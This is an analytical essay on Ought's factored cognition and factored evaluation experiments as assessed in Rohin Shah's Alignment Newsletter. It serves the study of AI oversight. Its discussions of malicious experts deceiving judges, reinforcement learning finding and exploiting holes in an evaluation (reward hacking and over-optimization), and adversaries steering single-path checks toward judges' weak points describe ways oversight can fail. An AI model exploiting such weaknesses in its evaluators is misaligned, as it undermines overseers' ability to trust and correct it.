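# Rohin Shah's newsletter assessments of Ought's factored cognition experiments

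## What Ought was testing and how the newsletter reported it

Factored cognition is a way of answering hard questions in which many people each do a small piece of the thinking and none of them needs to see the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organization in San Francisco, began testing it with groups of human participants in 2018. Much of the interest came from iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems that depends on people being able to split hard questions in this way. Paul Christiano, who proposed it, sat on Ought's board. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, followed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want).

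In 2018, Ought used "factored cognition" to mean splitting a question into subquestions to produce an answer. In 2019, it renamed this "factored generation" after it turned to "factored evaluation", in which participants split up the job of judging an answer that an expert has already given.

### Iterated amplification

To train a model, someone has to tell good answers from bad ones. For a task like designing a transit system, no one person can do that reliably. Iterated amplification tries to get the training signal from a person who works together with the model. One round goes like this:

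1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. This is amplification: the person and the copies together can do more than the model can alone.
3. A new model learns to produce the same answers quickly and without help, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning (training by reward). This is distillation.
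4. The new model takes the old one's place, so the person has better helpers for the next round.

At first the model gives the person nonsense answers. Shah explained in issue 40 of the Alignment Newsletter (January 2019) that the model can still learn as long as it and the person can together answer some questions that the model can't answer alone.

Distillation reduces the number of people needed to answer a question. If everyone who gets a question splits it in two, a tree with n levels of splitting contains 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people, which is 3 for one level and 2,047 for ten. Nobody could run a tree that large for every question. With distillation, each round needs only one person and two copies of a model, because each copy stands in for a whole branch of the tree. This assumes that the model accurately imitates that branch, and in 2018 machine learning was far from achieving this in rich domains.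 Ought mostly set that problem aside and worked on how to split questions.

If the process continues without limit, it approximates HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an idealized tree of people who each answer a question by passing subquestions to further people, who do the same. In the later *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, Shah wrote that iterated amplification and debate both aim at the answer such a tree would give. In debate, two players argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The factored cognition hypothesis is that the tree can do any task we care about. Shah called the hypothesis controversial, since many people have the intuition that thinking needs a lot of context.

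If the hypothesis is false, iterated amplification stops improving the model. The model learns from the person's combined answers, and extra copies of the model don't help the person with a question that nobody can split. Christiano formalized this problem, and Shah summarized his version in late January 2019 in issue 42 of the Alignment Newsletter, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. A policy is any fixed way of choosing what to do. Policy C is *reachable* from policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and amplifying each one gives something at least as good as the next. An *obstruction* is a division of all policies into two sets, L and H, such that amplifying a policy in L never gives one that matches any policy in H. People who work for a few minutes each would be in L, and the worry is that a specialist who has thought about a problem for a year is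 in H.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, had given a concrete example of this worry in an exchange that Shah covered in May 2018. He asked how agents who understand arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano replied that this was an empirical disagreement that experiments would hopefully resolve.

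The experiments in Christiano's 2018 paper on iterated amplification used simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two nodes in a graph, and a program split the tasks instead of a person. The system matched ordinary supervised learning with only slightly more training steps, even though it never had access to the correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training loop works when someone already knows how to split the task, but it doesn't show whether people can find a way to split a hard one.

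### Splitting a question into workspaces

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, described the method in talks to AI safety groups in April and May 2018. The basic unit is a workspace, which has one question, one person and a scratchpad. The person can reply, write notes or ask subquestions, and each subquestion goes to someone else in a new workspace. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, though they can include pointers, which are references to things too long to paste in, such as a whole book. If each person has only a short time, such as 15 minutes, nobody can build up an understanding of the whole problem.

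Stuhlmüller's easiest example was multiplication, shown here with numbers filled in. The first person sees "What is 32 × 14?" and asks two subquestions, "What is 30 × 14?" and "What is 2 × 14?" The person who gets 30 × 14 splits it again into 30 × 10 and 30 × 4, receives 300 and 120, and replies 420. The person who gets 2 × 14 replies 28. The first person adds 420 and 28 and replies 448. Whoever worked out 30 × 4 didn't know the original question and didn't need to, because the final answer is right if every step is right.

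Arithmetic problems are easy to split because arithmetic already has rules for splitting them. Stuhlmüller noted that workspaces of this kind can carry out any algorithm, so if the method fails on some problem, it will be because people with a few minutes each can't come up with the right program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, later demonstrated this generality by building an evaluator for the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, using only questions and answers. Ought reported that working through two small expressions by hand was enough for the software to evaluate every later expression automatically.

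The second half is harder. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually solved many simpler problems and picked up concepts and intuitions that make the next problem manageable. A group of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to write all of that down for one another, and Stuhlmüller admitted that it wasn't clear how they could.

Ought wanted to know whether decomposition can reproduce what a single person can do over a longer stretch of time, for essentially all important tasks, and if so, whether a large enough decomposition tree can go beyond every other systematic way of solving problems. For iterated amplification, the second question matters little unless the answer to the first is yes.

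### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah sent the first issue on 9 April 2018, to himself and one test recipient. According to his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), the newsletter had 889 subscribers a year later, more than the number of people working in AI safety. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that the project began at CHAI, the research center where Shah was a student, and had eight active summarizers by September 2019.

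A full entry has a summary of a paper or post, followed by a separate paragraph labeled "Rohin's opinion", where Shah comments on it. In issue 40, for example, Shah spent three paragraphs explaining how iterated amplification works and what Christiano's paper tested. In the opinion, Shah called this a new favorite explanation of the idea but warned that it leaves out a lot of Christiano's thinking. Some entries have only a summary, and others have only a title.

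In the retrospective, Shah called opinions probably the key feature of the newsletter. People write up ideas they think are important, so even honest write-ups lean positive, and a researcher who didn't do the work can help readers judge how much it matters. Shah also wanted the longer summaries to be good enough that most readers could skip the original. The newsletter therefore had some influence over how the field saw a small organization like Ought. Shah considered the risk that researchers would all adopt the same belief because they had read it in the newsletter, but wasn't too worried, because each issue covered so much that a single idea was unlikely to spread that way. Shah had little pushback to go on, since readers commented on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks.

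### The first sessions with several participants

By mid-2018 Ought had run only informal trials in which one person split up the questions alone. Such trials can't show much about isolation, because the person who writes a subquestion already knows what it is for. Ought said at the time that it should already have run basic tests with several people, and it planned some with about five participants.

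The results came in a progress update of 31 December 2018. Over the preceding two months, Ought (2018) had run seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, its web app for trees of questions. Each had 7 to 10 participants, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. The total was about 50 hours of participants' time, and part of that went on discussing strategy and giving feedback. (Ought spent about as many hours on Relay, an app in which people took turns on a single problem.)

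In six of the seven sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one workspace at a time and generally had 90 seconds for it, though the last session had no time limits. Participants who asked a subquestion could give it part of their time budget. Software assigned the work so that no two people were in the same workspace, effort was shared evenly among the main questions, and subquestions were finished before the questions they came from. Ought had first planned to have a human manager do this, but the manager found it harder than expected. In the second session, the group worked on five SAT questions, which produced five trees.

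The clearest finding was that splitting up a question made it much slower to answer. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours this way, a slowdown of at least sixfold and possibly well over tenfold. Ought compared these figures with the one-hour length of a session, which suggests that they measure elapsed time with several people working. In that case, the increase in total working time could be even larger.

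Slowness alone isn't much of an objection to iterated amplification. Nobody plans to run the full tree once the distilled model can reproce its answers with fewer resources, as it is supposed to, and Stuhlmüller had said in the talk that very resource-intensive procedures were fine as long as they were correct. But slowness did a lot of harm to the experiment, because participants had only an hour per session and solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. That may well be true, but the sessions can't confirm it, because an unfinished tree looks the same whether the group ran out of time or would never have reached an answer.

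Ought drew practical lessons from this:

- The 90-second limit did force people to split the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problem harder than it had to be. Ought now preferred to limit how much text could go in and out of a workspace, to 400 characters for example.
- Splitting questions is a skill. Ought wanted a mostly stable group who could get better at it together, and who agreed on conventions such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use well. The participants had proposed some conventions but didn't yet follow them consistently.
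- To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants with full background information and no limits, who directly answer the subquestions that seem least informative.

The oracles are a sensible fix, but whenever one answers a subquestion, the experimenters are assuming that ordinary participants could have answered it by splitting it further. If they are wrong, the tree looks more successful than it should.

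Ought called the sessions exploratory. They were meant to improve the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition, and Ought expected that to remain the case for at least a few more months. Its tentative conclusion was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, and thought it likely that the experiments hadn't yet reached the hard core of the problem.

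That caution looks right, and the data might justify more of it. The confidence about the SAT questions is a forecast, and the update gives no count of right and wrong answers to support it. The participants were also atypical. Stuhlmüller agreed in a forum comment that Ought had so far run small experiments with people who knew the research background, and planned longer ones with paid contractors. The task limits the results too, because one person can answer an SAT reading question in minutes. Success would have shown only that a group can reproduce a fairly modest individual ability. Participants could also rely on their ordinary grasp of English within each workspace. Ought expected later experiments to divide tasks much more finely, in ways closer to algorithms for reasoning with concepts, which is presumably harder to get right.

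A few weeks later, in a summary of Christiano's ideas in issue 42 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah mentioned in passing that one can study amplification with humans and that Ought was now doing so. In the opinion below the summary, Shah was "pretty optimistic" that a human thinking for a long time could reach what we would currently call superhuman performance. The question for amplification, Shah wrote, is whether people can get there in one particular, structured way. Six one-hour sessions on SAT questions hadn't done much to answer that. Shah refers to a "last update" in a later opinion on Ought's work.

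## From splitting tasks to checking experts' answers, 2019

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, so participants now judged answers instead of producing them. Ought's October 2019 progress update, *What we do and why*, illustrates the change with an example. In factored generation, a participant gets the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and returns a list. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one. Participants who find the choice too hard can split it into smaller questions and pass those on, much as in factored generation.

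Shah first covered the change in issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter, on 22 August 2019. The item was about "Delegating open-ended cognitive work", Stuhlmüller's notes on a talk from June.

### Getting honest work out of experts

In the talk, Stuhlmüller imagined someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to get laser eye surgery. Many experts could help, but suppose they care only about the score or payment their answer earns. The problem, which economists call a principal-agent problem, is to set up the exchange so that these experts are as helpful as ones who care about the person. It's manageable when anyone can see the outcome, as in a game of Go. It's much harder for a question like which charity to support, where results can take ten years to appear and are difficult to interpret even then. Checking the experts' reasoning isn't easy either, since people delegate to experts because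 the experts know more.

The answers to some questions are still easy to judge. Anyone can read ten Reddit posts about eye surgery and tell which of two summaries is better. Factored evaluation tries to combine judgments like that to evaluate answers to the large question.

To test this, Ought created an artificial gap in knowledge. The experts read a long Wikipedia article and the judge didn't, though the judge could check whether a quotation really came from it. One article was about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Stuhlmüller's example goes roughly like this:

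1. The judge sees the question "Could Project Habakkuk have worked?" and two answers. One blames fundamental problems with the approach. The other blames opposition from military commanders. Both sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article.
2. The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer, and learns that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete.
3. The judge asks how strong that argument is. This question also gets two competing answers: that it's strong, and that other claims refute it.
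4. Further questions lead to whether the presenters doubted that pykrete would work at scale. Each side now offers a quotation. One says that pykrete is bulletproof, and the other says that the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The second clearly answers the question, and choosing it takes no knowledge of the rest of the article.

One expert is told to be as accurate and honest as possible. The other has to trick the judge with an answer that sounds right but that anyone who had read the whole article would reject. When the moderator asked whether the honest expert also got a reward, Stuhlmüller said that this was the long-run plan, but that for now Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. So the experiments could show whether a judge's choices would reward honesty, but not whether that reward would make an expert honest who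 cared about nothing else.

Christiano, who also donated to Ought, had argued for this work in a LessWrong post in July. Machine learning trains a system to do well on something measurable, so at best the system behaves like an expert who works for that reward. A reward that gets human experts to reveal what they know might therefore do the same for AI. Christiano wanted the experiments to work at scale with people before AI systems were powerful enough to take part, and expected to learn enough along the way to substantially revise the scheme or reject it.

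One reader asked whether economists had already solved this problem. Someone replied that work on principal-agent problems usually assumes that people can find out the truth or see how a decision turned out, if only partly or at some cost. Ought wanted a method for cases where nobody can do either. Its experiments do have a known truth, the article, but the judge can't see it.

### What Shah thought the switch gained

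Shah's summary called this "a very natural problem". The opinion below it was less sure that the switch mattered for alignment. (Shah still used the name "factored cognition" for what Ought would soon call factored generation.)

Shah agreed that factored evaluation made Ought's work more relevant outside AI, because people everywhere have trouble delegating to experts. But Ought's main impact still seemed to be on alignment, and Shah wasn't sure what difference the switch made there.

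In the distillation step of iterated amplification, a model can learn by imitating the amplified system's answers, or by reinforcement learning with the system's judgments of answers as its reward. Shah concluded that switching from splitting tasks to checking experts' answers would be useful if reinforcement learning worked significantly better than imitation.

Shah also saw a drawback to factored evaluation. Repeated rounds of it train an agent that is good at evaluating tasks, but performing them requires either a second agent or one agent that learns both jobs. Factored generation needs only an agent that performs the task. Shah thought factored generation would presumably have the advantage if people have to split a task differently to perform it than to evaluate it.

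How much this drawback matters depends on how much easier evaluation is than answering. Ought's example in the October update is Sudoku, where a completed grid takes only 27 simple checks, one for each row, column and box, so an evaluator would be a small addition to a system that can solve the puzzle. But Ought cares most about questions such as which charity to support, and Stuhlmüller's talk was largely about why people can't simply check the answers to those. Ought had to find out through its experiments whether evaluating answers to such questions is still easier than producing them.

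### Imitation or reinforcement

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, replied that Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, had already given a reason to prefer reinforcement learning. The essay discusses a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. A copycat is appealing for safety because a perfect one never does anything the user wouldn't. But most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain, and the closest copy may be a bad one.

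Christiano's example is a robot learning to stack blocks by copying a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over exactly as the person does. Since stacking slowly never matches the person and knocking the pile over matches 5% of the time, the robot that copies best fails every time.

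The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more sophisticated measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, doesn't help. Measured from the robot's behavior to the person's, it is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is only ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

The trainer wants the slow success, and anyone who compared the two attempts would prefer it. Christiano therefore suggested falling back on maximization, for example of a rater's score. Factored evaluation supplies such a score. But Christiano also wanted to avoid some of maximization's problems, and thought it worth spending time trying to fix direct imitation.

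In the comments on issue 62, Christiano added that the argument is mostly about imitating an amplified agent. The amplified agent gets more capable with every round, so at some point the model can no longer match it. Another commenter doubted that this was a big issue and proposed a measure that gives credit for near misses, so that stacking blocks slowly counts as closer to stacking them fast than failing to stack them does. That seems right for blocks, but it's much less clear how to measure the distance between two written answers, because changing one word can make a correct answer wrong.

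This is a good partial answer to Shah. If models can't copy the amplified system well enough, they need a way to learn which imperfect answers are better, and factored evaluation provides one. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better overall, and Dai thought its problems might be the more serious ones.

Dai worried that the evaluation might have a security hole, some kind of bad answer that gets a high score. Reinforcement learning tries many answers and reinforces the ones that score well, so with enough computation it should eventually find the hole and learn to exploit it. Dai quoted the paper on recursive reward modeling, a related scheme, which says such gaming may be that scheme's greatest weakness. The paper also lists cases in which researchers avoided the problem, including Atari games, but Dai suspected that the systems in those cases hadn't searched hard enough.

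Christiano suggested keeping the model close to what an attempted imitation would do, but thought that people would have to fix the holes anyway. A competitive AI system needs to search many possible actions for the one with the highest rating, and that search will run into the same holes. He mostly hoped to solve this with "security amplification", which aims to make the amplified system harder to fool than the people in it.

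Dai had two objections. First, an overseer who decides to run a search knows the situation and can limit which candidates to try and how many, whereas reinforcement learning searches blindly. Second, security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human. Splitting a task is a bit like programming, so the way people split it can introduce new mistakes.

Later experience supports part of Dai's worry. In a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes "over-optimization", in which a model's true performance first improves and then gets worse as the model gets better at raising its score from a learned reward. This shows that the problem occurs in practice, though factored evaluation might not fail in the same way, because a learned reward is a cruder evaluator than a tree of judges.

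More recently, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defended imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rejecting six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016. This supports Dai's side on safety, at least for imitating ordinary humans. The robot that always knocks over the blocks is harmless but useless, which is a different problem.

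### The October update

Shah returned to Ought in issue 72, on 6 November 2019, with a summary of the progress update that Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, had published on 28 October. Shah now gave four reasons for the switch:

1. Experts who can answer the question may already exist. Factored evaluation can use their answers directly, and factored generation can't.
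2. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one.
3. Factored evaluation makes it easier to save time, for example by following only one branch of the tree.
4. A model that can't imitate the experts exactly needs something that distinguishes better behavior from worse.

For the fourth reason, Shah pointed readers to *Against mimicry*. Two and a half months earlier, he hadn't been sure what the switch did for alignment, and this reason is the most direct answer to that question.

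Shah's version of the third reason is milder than the original, mentioning only the time saved. Ought said a few experiments had shown it that factored generation needs "extremely large trees of work" for any task of interesting complexity. Experts could summarize whole branches, leaving only the hardest ones to be expanded. But if the people choosing those branches are adversaries trying to show that splitting the task fails, the set-up is already close to factored evaluation. So Ought changed methods partly because the old one was impractical to test with people, which matters for judging the factored cognition hypothesis.

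The experiments described in the update used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge might have to decide what a reviewer thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each went to a different judge, who had to choose between two new answers, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert, and could ask questions in turn. Nobody could lie about quotations or where they appeared in the text. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking more questions.

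By October, more than 60 participants were working a total of more than 150 hours a week, about three times the hours spent on all the 2018 Mosaic sessions combined. Ought was also recruiting paid contractors as judges and experts, so it no longer had to rely on people who already knew the research.

Shah explained that if judges reliably picked the honest answer, however powerful the malicious expert was, this would be strong evidence that the set-up gives experts a reason to be honest. But the result would have to hold for every possible malicious strategy, and human participants may not find the best ones. Ought therefore gave the malicious experts many advantages that the honest experts lacked, to simulate a much more capable opponent.

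This is a sensible way to make the test harder, and it is relevant to Dai's worry because the malicious expert looks for flaws in the evaluation, as reinforcement learning would. But neither Shah nor Ought listed the advantages in these write-ups, so it is hard to tell how strong the simulated opponent was. The advantages also can't make up for a trick that no participant thinks of.

### What went wrong in the experiments

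Ought had set up the experiments as a game, expecting players to develop good strategies as they tried to win. Some interesting tactics appeared, but many depended on the rules of the game or on the Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted strategies that would also work for other questions, and found that its own employees struggled to invent them too. It concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on the problem.

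The update describes four early attempts:

- Split each answer into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence on each one.
- Ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of it may mislead, and what evidence would help the judge most.
- Ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then follow it.
- Ask for a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, and then check the two arguments.

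Ought thought that all of these contained promising ideas but that none seemed sufficient alone. The third, for example, would work in any domain, but a malicious expert can recommend a bad procedure, so the judge then has to evaluate procedures.

Shah also reported that malicious experts sometimes won because of avoidable mistakes, such as a participant misreading the question or the text. Ought planned to give the same work to several people and let them vote. This works well for careless mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But if a deceptive answer fools each judge 60% of the time, the majority falls for it about 65% of the time, so voting makes things worse. How much voting would help depends on how many of the malicious experts' wins came from careless mistakes and how many from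 good deception. The update doesn't give this breakdown or an overall win rate.

Shah left out a third finding, that trees get large in factored evaluation too. In an extreme case, one tree ran for more than two months without a top-level answer. It had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. A tree can reach 42 subquestions in two levels if the first judge asks all six questions and the next six judges do the same (6 + 36), and another full level adds 216.

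Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path to explore and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. This makes trees much easier to finish, but the result depends on the experts choosing the right path. An honest expert who misses the weak point in a malicious argument may lose even though a full tree would have exposed that weak point.

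Ought also tested whether a language model could take over some of the splitting. It used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to build a system that broke factual questions into subquestions, searched Google and combined the results. The system correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a standard dataset. On estimation problems, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's steps matched human ones 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising, and kept working mainly with people.

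Shah thought the experiments showed "distinct progress" since the last update but were still too exploratory for "any big takeaways". His assessment is fair, and on one point more cautious than Ought's. At the end of 2018, Ought set a goal of running more experiments with several participants and reaching a point where it could gather substantial evidence on whether factored cognition is feasible. In October it counted that goal as done, though it said in the same update that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. The progress was mostly in the method, which now had a real adversary, a clear test of success and a much larger group of participants. But there was still little evidence about feasibility, because there were no win rates and some trees never finished.

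Shah concluded that if good strategies are this hard to come up with, training the people who oversee AI systems to give the right kind of feedback becomes particularly important. Shah's example was teaching them to reward only corrigible reasoning, which roughly means reasoning that keeps the AI helpful and open to human correction. The findings are consistent with this but don't really test it, because Ought hadn't compared trained judges with untrained ones. Training also requires a strategy to teach, and Ought's employees hadn't found a sufficient one either.

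Ought planned to deal with that first. Its staff would devise strategies that should work beyond reading comprehension, and participants would then try to carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. Shah was "particularly excited" for the next update, which might describe experiments powerful enough to support firmer conclusions.

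## The movie-review experiment and Shah's reading of it, 2020

The update Shah was waiting for came out on 11 January 2020. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought reported on a simpler experiment than its 2019 games. Experts wrote out a complete short argument at the start, and judges checked it one step at a time, rather than asking questions and following the answers wherever they led, as they had in 2019. Ought could now count how often the method got the right answer, which it hadn't done in October.

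### How the experiment worked

An expert read a random Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, attacked the steps of the tree with rebuttal quotes, passages that seemed to undermine them.

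Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim and quotes supported each subclaim. Some judges saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely that subclaim was. None of them saw the review or the rest of the tree. In debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner.

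At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their answers in two stages:

1. It took a chosen percentile of the judgments for a step. If four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The step passed if this number was above a chosen threshold.
2. It accepted the root claim as true only if every step passed. A single rejected step was enough to sink the whole argument.

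This "weakest-link" rule is strict because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. It was willing to lose some true ones.

Ought made 51 trees about 51 reviews and said it analyzed only the 49 that had enough judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them for the depth-2 trees, which averaged 4.2 steps.

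### What the numbers show

These results use the settings that Ought found to work best for each depth. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
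| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

A rule that rejected every claim would be right about 51% of the time, so 69% is a modest improvement.

The method got 33 of 51 trees right at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, only one more. The totals differ because the first two columns still include the two trees that Ought said it had left out. On the 49 trees that all the columns share, depth 1 must have been right on 31 to 33, or 63% to 67%.

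The comparison between depth 2 and depth 1 matters more than the one with depth 0. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so judges don't split the work of evaluating it. Its better score than depth 0 shows that people judge a claim more accurately when they can read evidence for and against it, which isn't surprising. Different judges check different parts of one argument only at depth 2. Ought acknowledged that its results don't show whether depth 2 is any better than depth 1. Depth 2 even had a slight advantage, because judges at the top of the tree could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw up to 200 characters of quotes.

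The settings also make the results look better than they are. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with a precision above 80%. At depth 0, the judges had no basis for judging the claims, and their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. The best settings still produced a precision of 100%, because they accepted only two claims, both of which happened to be true.

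At depth 2, the best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments is close to the lowest, so in practice the most skeptical judge decided each step. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 59% and precision to 60%. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55% and the method accepted only a quarter of the true claims.

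The results were noisy but contained some signal. Ought took the 25th percentile of judgments for each step and found a step below 25% in nine trees with false root claims, but in only one tree with a true root claim. So judges who saw a small part of an argument did sometimes find its weak point. With 49 trees and settings chosen afterwards, it is much harder to tell how often they do.

### Why the judges went wrong

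To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It counted nine false positives (false claims that the method accepted) and twelve false negatives (true claims that the method rejected).

One false positive was the claim that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who has read the whole review would understand that these words refer to immature adults in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence for this was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters in rebuttal.

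In another case, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, which couldn't explain a flaw in the first expert's argument.

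The false negatives often came from reviews that imply something without stating it. One review spends a paragraph on the small humiliations of a woman named Ruth, including a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so an expert who has to prove with short quotes that the reviewer liked it has little evidence to use.

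Ought proposed four changes it hadn't yet tried: letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, making individual steps simpler, checking root claims more carefully and building larger trees.

### Shah's opinion in issue 86

Shah covered the experiment in issue 86 of the Alignment Newsletter, on 12 February 2020. In the summary, Shah gave the accuracies for depths 1 and 2, noted that they came from tuning after the fact, and explained the main causes of both kinds of error. In the opinion section, Shah "wouldn't read too much into" the low accuracy at depth 2. Shah thought it quite plausible that the problem was specific to movie reviews, and that the method could do better where answers are clearer.

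Ought's analysis partly supports this. In three of the nine false positives, the root claim wasn't necessarily false, and in five of the twelve false negatives, it wasn't clearly true. The "right" answer was therefore doubtful in 8 of the 21 errors, and a subject with clearer answers should produce fewer errors of this kind. Ought also suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

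Of the nine false positives, eight involved steps that were too complex, and eight involved judges failing to notice that key evidence was missing. People make both mistakes in arguments about any subject. A clearer subject than movie reviews would probably raise the accuracy, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

Ought concluded that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, which fits Shah's summary. It also concluded that participants disagreed a lot about the same steps, so the method was "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. It thought larger trees, more varied evidence and different guidelines should improve the results.

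Shah left out the second conclusion, which is the most important qualification of the 69% figure. Judges who read the same few lines gave widely different probabilities, and their average was usually above 50% even for false claims, so the results depended heavily on the settings. Newsletter readers would have learned that the accuracy was low, but not that combining the same judgments differently could remove most of the improvement over chance.

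Shah also wrote that "a new judge" marks each claim valid or invalid, and listed pooling several judgments among the possible remedies. Ought already pooled at least four judgments for every step. Shah may have had in mind Ought's recommendation to pool more when choosing root claims and building trees. Neither pooling more judgments per step nor the voting Ought planned in 2019 would help much with the argument about the Chinese ban, because judges tended to overlook the same gap.

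More recent evidence on pooling judgments is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged debates between AI models about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With weighted voting, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method for human judges. But this gain was only about three percentage points larger than the gain for individuals, and when AI models were the judges, no method of combining their judgments significantly improved accuracy. The human and AI judges also read whole debates instead of isolated steps, so the result may not carry over to claim trees.

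### Would larger trees help?

Both Ought and Shah thought that larger trees could reduce the errors by giving experts room to explain an ambiguous quote or build up evidence that no single sentence contains. Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would eventually be reliable for more kinds of claims than a tree of depth 2.

The weakest-link rule works against this, because every additional step is another chance to reject a true claim. The table below shows an illustrative calculation, not results from the experiment. It assumes that every step of a true claim's tree is sound and that judges pass each step with the same probability, independently of the others.

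| Chance that a sound step passes | True claim survives 4 steps | True claim survives 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | about 1% |
| 99% | 96% | 67% |

At 90% per step, a tree ten times as large would reject almost every true claim. To keep the survival rate at about two thirds, judges would have to make a tenth as many mistakes per step. Ought's judges were further from this than the first row suggests. They accepted 10 of 24 true claims in trees of about four steps, which on the same assumptions means that a step passed only about 81% of the time. (Some of those steps were badly made, so judges weren't always wrong to reject them. And if mistakes cluster in a few difficult trees, more of the others survive than the calculation implies.)

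Larger trees could still work if they made each step much easier, as Ought intended. Much of the difficulty in the experiment came from fitting a complicated argument into a few steps. The success of larger trees therefore depends on how quickly mistakes per step fall as the steps get smaller, and comparing depths 1 and 2 provides almost no evidence about that.

A different aggregation rule would also change the results. Three subclaims might each be enough to support the root claim, in which case rejecting one shouldn't matter. A rule that accounted for this would keep many true claims from being rejected, though a malicious expert could exploit it by adding plausible but irrelevant support.

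Another option is to judge only one path through the tree, as debate does. If every claim has three subclaims, a four-level tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 steps, but a path from top to bottom has only four. At 90% accuracy per step, a true claim would survive 66% of the time instead of 1%. But as in Most Interesting Branch, Ought's single-path version from 2019, the result depends on the opposing expert finding the flaw. A malicious expert can also steer the path toward the step that judges are most likely to get wrong.

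### The debate experiments in the same issue

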